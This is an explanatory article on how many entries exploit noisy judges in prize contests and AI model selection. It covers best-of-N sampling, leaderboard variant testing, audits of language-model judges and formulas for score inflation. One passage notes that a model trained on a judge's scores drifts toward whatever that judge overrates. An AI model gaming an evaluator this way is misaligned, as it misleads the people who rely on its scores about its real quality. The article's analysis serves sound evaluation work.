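# How the number of entries exploits noisy judges, in prize contests and AI model selection

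## Prize contests and model selection as one problem

A prize contest lets an organiser obtain something good without knowing beforehand who can supply it. The organiser announces a reward, contestants send in entries, a judge scores them, and the highest score wins. Architectural competitions and programming contests work this way. AI developers use much the same procedure when they have a model write many answers to one question, or train many versions of a model, and keep whichever scores highest with some evaluator.

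Judges make mistakes in both prize contests and AI model selection. Someone who submits enough entries will eventually submit one that the judge overrates, so many mediocre entries can beat a single good one, and the winning score tends to overstate the quality of the winning entry.

### Four forms of the same procedure

Economists often model a prize contest as a search. In *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) let each player draw values at random, pay a fixed cost per draw and stop at will. A draw can represent a prototype or a draft design. The player who submits the highest value always wins the whole prize, so the model has no judging error. *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* (2024) includes such error. Each idea produces a signal equal to its quality plus a random error, and reviewers accept the idea if the signal clears a cutoff. The cutoff is set so that the accepted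 ideas exactly fill the available places, so a poor idea with a lucky error can take the place of a good idea with an unlucky one.

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest AI counterpart to a prize contest. A language model generates text partly at random, so asking it the same question N times yields N different answers. A judge scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The judge may be a reward model (a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer), a general language model with grading instructions, or a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code gives the expected results).

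Developers also select among whole models. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages, and usually several variants with different settings. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a provider typically ends development with several variants of similar overall strength, each better at different tasks, and has to pick one to release. Some systems repeat this kind of selection automatically. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions, tests each rewrite on a small set of tasks and keeps it if it scores better than the current version.

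Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the votes into a rating for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Laboratories can also enter unreleased models under anonymous labels. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the provider receives those results privately, and the public list shows only models that are available to the public or soon will be.

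| Setting | Contestant | Entry | Judge | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contest | A person or firm | A design, paper or prototype | A person or panel | Money, a contract, publication |
| Best-of-N sampling | The model that writes the answers | One sampled answer | A reward model, language model or unit tests | The system returns that answer to the user |
| Checkpoint selection | The training run and the team behind it | A checkpoint or model variant | A benchmark or validation set | Release, or a place as the base for further work |
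| Public leaderboard | A laboratory | A model variant | Voters, plus the method that turns votes into ratings | Rank and the publicity that comes with it |

"Entry" and "candidate" mean the same thing here: one item that the judge scores. "Judge" covers anything that assigns a score, including a benchmark.

### What a score contains

True quality is whatever the organiser wants to select for, such as the usefulness of an answer to the person who asked. The organiser never observes it directly. A score mixes it with two kinds of error:

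score = true quality + shared bias + judge noise

Judge noise differs from entry to entry and would average out over independent judgments. Shared bias is error in the same direction across repeated judgments, or across several judges, of the same entry. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, builds a general model of selection from noise and shared bias, and separates the lasting preferences of one evaluator from those that all the evaluators on a panel share. The distinction matters because whether an error averages out can depend on whether the organiser reruns one judge or adds others. A language model that scores long answers higher will do so again on a second run, so rerunning it leaves the bias in the score, while adding a second judge with different preferences might cancel it.

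Rerunning a judge on the same submissions reveals its noise. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI judges in wargames, defines the "noise floor" as the share of outcomes that change when the same judge rules again. A judge with a noise floor of zero would be consistent, but it could still make the same errors every time.

Reliability, written R, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. At R = 1 the scores rank the entries perfectly, and at R = 0 the winner is decided by chance.

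A verifier is a judge that returns only pass or fail. Its true-positive rate is the probability that it passes a correct candidate, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it passes a wrong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) writes these as τ and f, with p for the probability that a candidate is correct. A random candidate is then both correct and accepted with probability τp, and accepted with probability τp + f(1 − p). Suppose τ is 0.9 and f is 0.1. If half of the model's answers to a task are correct, 90% of the accepted answers are correct. On a harder task where 2% of the model's answers are correct, only about 16% of the accepted answers are correct.

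Sampling until something passes does not fix this. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that extra samples cannot lower a verifier's false-positive probability, which therefore limits the method's accuracy however many samples are drawn. Their examples include HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of programming problems whose unit tests check only some of the ways a program can fail.

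### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The idea that winning is evidence of error comes from the oil industry. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco). According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to prevent a repeat of a lease sale in which Arco won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. Their 1971 paper, "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations", introduced the winner's curse.

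Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes several companies bidding for the drilling rights to one tract, which is worth the same to all of them. Each company's experts estimate the tract's value. The estimates are right on average, but oil is hard to measure from the surface, so some are far too high and others far too low. Companies with higher estimates bid more, so the winner is likely to be the one whose experts overestimated most. It may then lose money, or it may make a profit but find the tract worth less than its experts estimated. Thaler counts both outcomes as the winner's curse. The second is the version that carries over to contests and model selection.

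More rivals make matters worse. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a company that wins against two or three others may feel fine, while one that wins against fifty should feel "ill".

Their evidence included the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26%. As Thaler notes, such gaps are consistent with the winner's curse but don't prove that anyone bid irrationally. Analyses of later returns disagree. One that he cites covered 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico from 1954 to 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, with 62% of the leases dry. Another, which used a lower discount rate and different assumptions about prices, found that the companies made money, but that 12 of 18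 bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

Classroom experiments leave less room for argument because the experimenter knows the true value. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

*On Competitive Bidding* formally restates the oilmen's hypothesis in a way that applies well beyond auctions. A company's estimates can be correct on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too high on the tracts it wins, because it is more likely to win a tract when its estimate is too high.

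Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a choice without an auction. An analyst with no rivals and no wish to exaggerate estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. In the simplest case, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. Picking the highest of several honest estimates is therefore enough to produce disappointment. The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed their simulated figures but not this pattern.

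The two curses differ in who suffers and what that party can do about it. In an oil auction the winning bidder suffers, and a company that understands this can bid less than its estimate. In a prize contest the winner keeps the prize, and the organiser suffers by getting an entry worse than its score indicated. Prize contests and AI selection therefore belong with the optimizer's curse, although Arbuzov derives both curses from a single rule, "take the highest judgment". In the auction many judges assess one item, so all the variation between their estimates is error. In selection one judge assesses many items, and because part of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality, the top scorer is usually better than average, though not as good as its score suggests.

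Even researchers who study decision-making often overlook the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decision-making from the journal *Management Science*. All but two evaluated their proposed policies with a method that the winner's curse biases upward.

### Three harms that need different remedies

People who complain about noisy selection may be concerned about an exaggerated score, a poor choice, or how much contestants spend. Fresh tasks can correct the score, a more accurate judge can improve the choice, and limits or fees can change the spending.

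**The winner's score is too high.** Hu and Tang define inflation as a candidate's score on the tasks used for selection minus its accuracy on held-out tasks, which played no part in the selection. In their main experiment, inflation reached 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop selected on only 16 tasks. A score can be inflated even when the selection does no damage. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, in Chatbot Arena, and the copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052. A laboratory that published only the higher rating would release the same model whichever copy it chose. Arena objected in its reply to the study that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, and publishing only the higher rating overstates the model because the gap is noise.

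Noise can lift a worse entry above a better one, and so can a bias that favours particular entries. A bias that raises every score equally cannot change the winner, as Arbuzov points out, though it does make the winning score too high. Similarly, an organiser who subtracts the same expected inflation from every score gets a more accurate winning score but the same winner, which may still be the wrong entry.

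Whether a leaderboard ranking is wrong depends on whether its readers want to compare released models or the general ability of the laboratories behind them. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly weaker on average than the other. The laboratory with the weaker family tested several variants in private and published the best scorer, while its rival submitted a single model. The weaker family ranked higher. But variants differ in skill as well as luck, so the published one may have been the better model. Arena defends private testing on this ground, arguing that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model.

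**Contestants spend on volume instead of quality.** Ozdenoren and Erkurt calculate how much contestants spend when the number of draws has no limit. With N players, a cost of c per draw and a prize of W, each player keeps drawing until a draw lands in the top Nc/W of the distribution. If ten contestants pay $1,000 per draft and compete for $100,000, each keeps drafting until a draft lands in the top 10%. That takes ten drafts on average and costs each of them $10,000, or $100,000 altogether. Total spending equals the prize whatever the distribution of quality, and a contestant's expected profit is zero. Better judging would not help, because the judge in this model makes no errors. The model does not measure how much good work the drafts displace, because its contestants can only draw again.

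*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a project to improve a virtual cell, a computer model of how cells behave, with at most two official evaluations a day. The team used 47. It expected 36 of those submissions to improve on its record, and 23 did. The success rate held steady through the month, but the gains shrank, and each of the last four records beat the previous one by about as much as a change of random seed alone would shift the score. Nine of the 47 submissions were probes, which the team made to answer a question without expecting a gain.

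### Where the analogy is weakest

Contest theory is largely about contestants' motives, which a sampler lacks. Ozdenoren and Erkurt credit Christian Terwiesch and Yi Xu with splitting the effect of an additional contestant in two. The parallel-path effect is the gain from having more entries, which makes an exceptional one more likely. The incentive effect is the change, usually a reduction, in each contestant's effort when rivals join. A language model that writes a hundred answers does not put less effort into each one because there are ninety-nine others. Best-of-N sampling therefore has only a parallel-path effect, and contest rules that work by changing effort would not affect it.

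A laboratory with models on a public leaderboard is a contestant. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Arena says any provider may test as many variants as the platform has room for. Laboratories can also shape an entry to suit the judge. In an April 2025 post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters.

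Testing many variants and tailoring one variant exploit different errors. Testing many variants exploits noise, which Arena now addresses by marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. New votes do much less to correct for tailoring, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones. Training a model on a judge's scores can have the same effect as tailoring, without any motive on the model's part, because the model's answers drift towards whatever that judge overrates.

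Contests and model selection differ in two more ways that don't involve incentives. Simple contest models assume that entries are independent draws and are judged once. In the loops that Hu and Tang study, the candidates are rewrites of a single text, so their errors are similar, and every generation is scored on the same small set of tasks. The number of entries is also easier to find out in some settings than in others. Whoever runs a best-of-N system knows N, but a contest judge rarely learns how many drafts a contestant threw away, and someone reading a leaderboard sees the published model without the variants that lost to it in private.

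## Measuring how well a judge can pick a winner

An organiser can find out how far to trust a judge before the selection begins. This requires a sample of prompts like those in the real selection, several candidates for each prompt, and a trusted label for every candidate, such as an expert's score or a check against a known answer. The judge scores every candidate twice, and the organiser compares the two rounds with each other and with the labels. In a prize contest, the brief replaces the prompt, and past entries can serve as candidates.

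### Scoring the same entries twice

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) offers a simple template for repeated scoring. Two small open models score each response three times, from 0 to 100, under the same instructions. The study reports the share of responses that get the same score all three times, and it reports agreement with human ratings separately.

Some judges often give different verdicts on the same item. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had several language models judge the same items three times. On MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbot answers, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Consistency depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more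 than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. The audit should therefore use the same temperature as the real selection.

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, all at temperature 0. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 out of 1 for consistency. Yet when comparing two answers, they favored one position more than 60% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

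Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score 2,377 student essays at least three times each to test how much repeated scoring helps. One or two scorings were enough for a stable result, but the judges' correlation with human scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.56. Averaging more scorings did not make the judges as accurate as a second trained person.

### Measuring the decision itself

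The labels show whether the judge picks good candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses two measures. Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge's choice is the candidate with the best label. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Q_judge is the average label of the candidates the judge picks. Q_random is the average when candidates are picked at random, and Q_best is the average when the candidate with the best label is always picked. Recovery is 0% for a judge that does only as well as random picking and 100% for one that always picks the best candidate.

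If a prompt has four answers with labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice earns 0.74 on average. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to choose at random, so recovery on this prompt is zero. If the judge prefers the 0.70 answer, recovery is about −27%, even though that answer is the second best.

Ties need a count of their own, because accuracy figures often leave them out. Let t be the share of pairs on which the judge gives both answers the same score, and a its accuracy on the remaining pairs. With random tie-breaking, the judge picks the better of two answers with probability

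(1 − t)a + t/2

A judge that is right on 80% of the pairs it separates, but ties on 60% of all pairs, picks the better answer only 62% of the time.

### Why overall correlation misleads

Developers often validate a judge with a single correlation between its scores and the labels, taken over all answers to all prompts. This correlation depends on how well the judge tells easy prompts from hard ones, as well as how well it compares answers to the same prompt. Nearly every model answers the easy prompts well, and no model answers the hardest ones well, so a judge can get a good correlation by recognising which prompts are easy, even if it can't tell two answers to the same prompt apart. Recognising easy prompts doesn't help it pick a winner, because the candidates all answer the same prompt.

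The two parts can be separated by writing each score as the average for its prompt plus a deviation from that average, and doing the same for the labels:

score = prompt average + s
label = prompt average + l

The deviations sum to zero within each prompt, so the covariance of scores and labels is the covariance of the prompt averages plus the covariance of s and l. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

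r_overall = √(b_S b_L) × r_between + √(w_S w_L) × r_within

Here b_S and b_L are the between-prompt shares of the variance in scores and labels, and w_S and w_L are the within-prompt shares. The within-prompt correlation, r_within, is the correlation between s and l, and it is the only part relevant to selection.

In Landesberg's main experiment, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, so the weights in the formula are about 0.77 for the between-prompt correlation and 0.22 for the within-prompt correlation. The overall correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Picking a winner depends on distinguishing answers to the same prompt, and that ability contributed only 0.06 of the 0.47. With the same weights and between-prompt correlation, a judge that could not distinguish them would still reach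 0.41, and one whose scores tracked the labels perfectly within each prompt would reach only 0.63.

If quality and judging errors are normally distributed and there are no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, r_within, for any number of candidates. A candidate whose score is one standard deviation above the prompt's average has an expected quality r_within standard deviations above average. The judge's winner has the highest of N scores, so its expected quality, measured from the prompt's average, is r_within times that of the best candidate.

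### A test on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and compared four answers to each. Two came from the same setup of Llama 3.3 70B, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. The judge, identified in the paper as a 2025 version of GPT-5, scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg used reference scores supplied with the data as the labels.

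The judge's recovery was only 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%), even though its correlation of 0.47 might have seemed good enough to justify using it. Its top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with about 25% for random choice among four answers.

Ties explain part of this. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the labels tied in 16.1%. On pairs where neither the scores nor the labels tied, the judge was right 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as coin flips lowered its accuracy to 55.2%.

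Breaking most of the ties improved accuracy only slightly. On a subset of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score 99% of the time. Scoring each answer five times and averaging the scores reduced that to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%.

The same weakness appeared in five other judges, which Landesberg tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Pairs tied | Recovery |
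|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Recovery is within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation in every row, as the simple model predicts. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection starts to be useful under these conditions when the within-prompt correlation reaches about 0.4. GPT-5.2, the newest of the five judges, is well above that, so the weak result in the main experiment does not show a limit on AI judges in general.

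It is also unclear what the main experiment compares. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark with 5,000 Arena prompts and the same kinds of answers, in which GPT-5 produced the reference scores and a much cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, was the judge. The later paper takes its labels from that benchmark and names the same version of GPT-5 as its judge. If both descriptions are right, the experiment measures how far one model agrees with itself under different conditions, without using people's opinions of the answers. Landesberg acknowledges that the labels are only a proxy for true quality. Random error in the labels would also make the judge look worse than it is.

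A judge's measured skill depends heavily on which candidates are in the trial set. The data included a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt. Adding it to the comparison raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at choosing among the four serious answers. An audit should therefore use candidates as similar to one another as those in the real selection.

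In most best-of-N systems the candidates are very similar, because one model writes them all. Landesberg tested this case in a small pilot, in which Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts and GPT-4.1-mini judged them. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain with so few prompts. Even in the main data, with labels on about 500 prompts, the confidence interval for recovery was 17% to 29%.

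Overall correlation is less misleading when labels vary more within prompts. On a set of mathematics problems with 32 answers each, marked right or wrong, 70% of the variance in labels was within prompts. The overall and within-prompt correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

### Scoring answers separately or in pairs

In pointwise judging, the judge scores each answer separately; in pairwise judging, it sees two answers and is asked which is better. Landesberg compared the two methods on the same 7,000 pairs with the same judge. Switching from pointwise to pairwise judging reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%.

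Pointwise scoring had tied 3,662 pairs in which the labels favoured one answer. Pairwise judging chose a side in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. The judge could therefore tell many of these answers apart, but scoring them separately had hidden the difference. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raised recovery for both methods.

These results are for a choice between two answers, and the evidence for four is mixed. In one analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery was 51.3% when answers were ranked by their wins in pairwise comparisons, against 20.7% for pointwise scoring. But almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons that four answers require. When Landesberg ran all six, pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring. Recovery was 12.3% against 26.2% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% against 79.8% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Pairwise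 judging also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that AI providers charge for). Its cost grows quickly with the number of candidates, because comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or six for four candidates and 120 for sixteen.

The 79.8% recovery is also nearly four times the 21.0% in the main experiment, although the paper names GPT-5 as the judge in both. Forty prompts give only a rough estimate, but a gap this large is another reason not to treat 21.0% as a measure of GPT-5's ability.

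Pairwise judging also brings in position bias, so the audit should show every pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. Raw agreement with people is a poor summary of the results, because two judges will agree on some pairs by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which luck alone would make them agree. In Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of the pairs where people had a preference, but its kappa over the benchmark was 0.51. A judge that does well on one benchmark can also do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers.

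### From single pairs to a full field

Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how well a judge performs in best-of-N selection. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Time to REFLECT* with AI research agents, which search for sources and write reports. They copied records of the agents' work and planted one error in each copy, such as an invented citation or a search that ignored part of the question. Two annotators checked that each copy contained the intended error and that the original did not. The benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs, and a judge succeeds on a pair if it gives the original a strictly higher score.

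None of the 14 judges did well when they scored whole records or reports. The best accuracy was 45.7% on reasoning errors, 54.5% on tool-use errors and 47.5% on errors in final reports. Because a tie counts as a failure, a result below 50% doesn't mean that the judge preferred the flawed version. Judging one step at a time raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning errors from 37.1% to 55.7%.

Wang and colleagues then placed each original among four to seven flawed versions and checked whether it received the highest score. Accuracy fell for both kinds of material, but more for the long records of the agents' work than for the final reports, which are shorter and easier to compare.

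Some of that fall is expected because the original has to win more comparisons. A judge that ranked the original above each flawed version 80% of the time would rank it above all five only 33% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The expected fall is smaller than that because every comparison uses the same score for the original. The result shows that the audit should use as many candidates per prompt as the real selection will, but not that judges become less perceptive in a larger field.

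### Two committees for the same papers

Organisers can audit human judges in a similar way by giving the same entries to two separate panels. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has done this twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. They report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 (25.9%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

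Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe a larger experiment from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They duplicated a random 10% of submissions without telling the committees. Of the 882 papers analyzed, 203 (23.0%) received opposite decisions. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. About half of the papers accepted by one committee (50.6%) were rejected by the other.

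Some of this disagreement was about papers near the borderline. It fell to 16.0% when neighbouring decisions were counted as consistent if a committee had marked its own decision as changeable. Some authors replied in detail only to the committee that had given them better scores, which may also have affected the result.

The most important finding for anyone running a contest is that the two committees rarely agreed on the top papers. One recommended 29 papers for oral or "spotlight" presentations and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. On average, 88.8% of one committee's top choices were missing from the other's list, compared with about 97% if the choices had been random. A contest with a single winner is even more selective than these committees were.

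Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that selected papers by the length of their reference lists would agree and still choose badly. They also found no significant correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores and later citations for the papers accepted in 2014. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the accepted papers all scored within a fairly narrow range, which weakens any correlation. But a judge choosing a winner also has to separate entries within a narrow range.

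### Turning the audit into estimates

To predict what happens as entries multiply, the organiser needs the spread of true quality among competing candidates, the judge noise, and the part of the error that repeats when the judge scores the same candidate again. Two rounds of scores and one set of labels are enough for a first estimate. With everything measured as a deviation from the prompt's average, the two scores of one candidate are

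s₁ = q + b + e₁
s₂ = q + b + e₂

where q is true quality, b is the repeating error and e is noise. If these are unrelated to one another, then

variance of noise = Var(s₁ − s₂) / 2
variance of true quality = Cov(s, l)
variance of repeating error = Cov(s₁, s₂) − Cov(s, l)

The last two lines also assume that labels and scores are on the same scale and that errors in the labels are unrelated to the judge's errors.

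Suppose the scores within a prompt have a variance of 100, the differences between the two rounds have a variance of 40, and the covariance with the labels is 30. Noise then accounts for 20 of the 100, true quality for 30 and repeating error for 50. Reliability, R, is 0.30. Rescoring every candidate many times would remove the noise but raise R only to 30/80, or about 0.38.

The judge's scores and the labels often differ in scale. In Landesberg's data, when two labels differed by ten points, the judge's scores differed by only 1.8. Squaring the within-prompt correlation gives an estimate of R that does not depend on scale. A correlation of 0.27 gives an estimate of about 0.07. If the labels are noisy, the square should be divided by their reliability, which requires a second set of labels to estimate.

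A judge at temperature 0 will give nearly identical results in its two rounds. Its estimated noise will therefore be close to zero, and almost all its error will appear as repeating error, which can still put the wrong candidate on top.

The 2014 NeurIPS scores show how the estimates can go wrong without trusted labels. Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance in scores into 1.28 for quality as all reviewers saw it, 1.27 for each reviewer's own opinion of the paper, and 0.24 for how generous each reviewer was in general. After correction for generosity, R for a single reviewer is about 0.50. If the reviewers' opinions were independent, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee shared some errors, perhaps through discussion, which inflated the variance attributed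 to quality.

If different judges score different entries, the winner can depend on how severe each judge is. The 12 AI judges in Sunkavalli's study differed in average severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Replacing a judge with another version from the same provider changed its scores by up to 133 points, and four of five such replacements also changed its agreement with human scores. The estimates therefore apply only to the version tested, and an organiser who changes the version needs to repeat the audit.

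## Calculating how much volume inflates the winning score

If an organiser knows how much entries vary in true quality and how large the judge's errors are, they can use a short calculation to predict how far the winning score will exceed the winner's true quality for any number of entries.

### The normal selection model

Suppose the entries' true quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation s. The judge's score for each entry is its true quality plus an unrelated error, which is also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation e. If the judge scores each entry only once, an error that would recur on a second scoring misleads the organiser as much as random noise does. As Arbuzov points out, e therefore has to cover both.

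The variances of unrelated quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and reliability is

R = s² / (s² + e²)

Let k(N) be the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores have the same shape, stretched by √(s² + e²), so the highest of N scores averages

μ + k(N) × √(s² + e²)

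Only part of this lead over the mean is real. The covariance of quality and score is s², because the error is unrelated to quality, and dividing it by the variance of the scores gives R. An entry that scores x therefore has an expected quality of

μ + R(x − μ)

The organiser picks the winner by score alone, so this holds for the winner as it does for any other entry. Its lead splits into two parts:

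true quality above the mean = R × k(N) × √(s² + e²)
inflation = (1 − R) × k(N) × √(s² + e²)

The true part also equals k(N) × s × √R. The best of N entries is on average k(N) × s better than the mean, so the recovery measured in the audit is √R, which is the correlation between score and quality.

In the earlier audit example, the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and R is 0.30. With 16 entries, k(N) is 1.77, so the winner scores 17.7 points above the mean. It is only 5.3 points better than the average entry, so its score is inflated by 12.4 points.

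### How fast the highest draw rises

The exact value of k(N) is an integral over all values of z:

k(N) = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. Any of the N draws can be the highest, and a draw at z is the highest only if the other N − 1 fall below it. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives a few lines of Python for a closely related integral, the expected distance from the lowest draw to the highest, which is twice k(N). Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a formula that needs only a calculator and works from N = 2 to 100 million:

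k(N) ≈ (0.2069 × ln ln N + 0.942)⁴

The table gives k(N) and applies it to two judges. The entries' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The better judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 (R = 0.5), and the worse judge's 2 (R = 0.2). In the table, "quality" means the winner's true quality above the mean of the entries.

| Entries, N | k(N) | Quality, e = 1 | Inflation, e = 1 | Quality, e = 2 | Inflation, e = 2 |
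|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

With s = e = 1 and 16 entries, the winner's score averages 1.77 × √2, or 2.50, above the mean, and half of that, 1.25, is true quality. With 100 entries, the score averages 3.55 above the mean and the true quality 1.77. Judging more than six times as many entries therefore improves the winner's true quality by 0.52 and raises the winning score by twice that.

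A high winning score may be a sign of a poor judge. With 16 entries, the worse judge's winner scores 3.95 but has a true quality of 0.79, while the better judge's winner scores 2.50 and has a true quality of 1.25.

In this model, more entries never lower the winner's expected quality, because k(N) rises with N and R is never negative. More entries also increase inflation, by (1 − R)/R points for each point of real improvement, whatever the number of entries. That is one point of inflation at R = 0.5, four at R = 0.2, and about 13 at R = 0.07, the estimate for the judge in Landesberg's main experiment.

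These figures are averages, and a particular winner can deserve its score or better. When s = e, the probability of this is exactly 1/(N + 1), or 1 in 17 with 16 entries and 1 in 101 with 100. This is because the winner's inflation is then proportional to the highest of N standard normal draws minus one further draw. The winner deserves its score or better when the further draw is the largest of all N + 1, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1).

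### A ceiling for quick estimates

Researchers often replace k(N) with √(2 ln N), which is always larger. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) contains a short proof. For any positive t,

exp(t × k(N)) ≤ average of exp(t × highest draw) ≤ N × exp(t²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because the largest of N positive terms cannot exceed their sum, and each term averages exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives k(N) ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it also equals √(2 ln N).

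The ceiling is well above the true value when there are few candidates. Hu and Tang note that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the true value is 1.03. For 100 candidates, it gives 3.03, while the true value is 2.51.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) applies this upper bound to a real search over harnesses, the software that runs a model through its tasks. Each round keeps the candidate with the best score on 48 tasks, and the score from a single run has a standard deviation of 0.023. For 10 to 30 candidates, the bound on inflation is 0.05 to 0.06. That is above the study's threshold of 0.035, so the researchers remeasured three single-run results before reporting them. Averaging four runs halves the noise and lowers the bound to between 0.025 and 0.030. If the noise is normal and the candidates are equally good, the exact k(N) gives lower figures for single runs, 0.035 to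 0.047.

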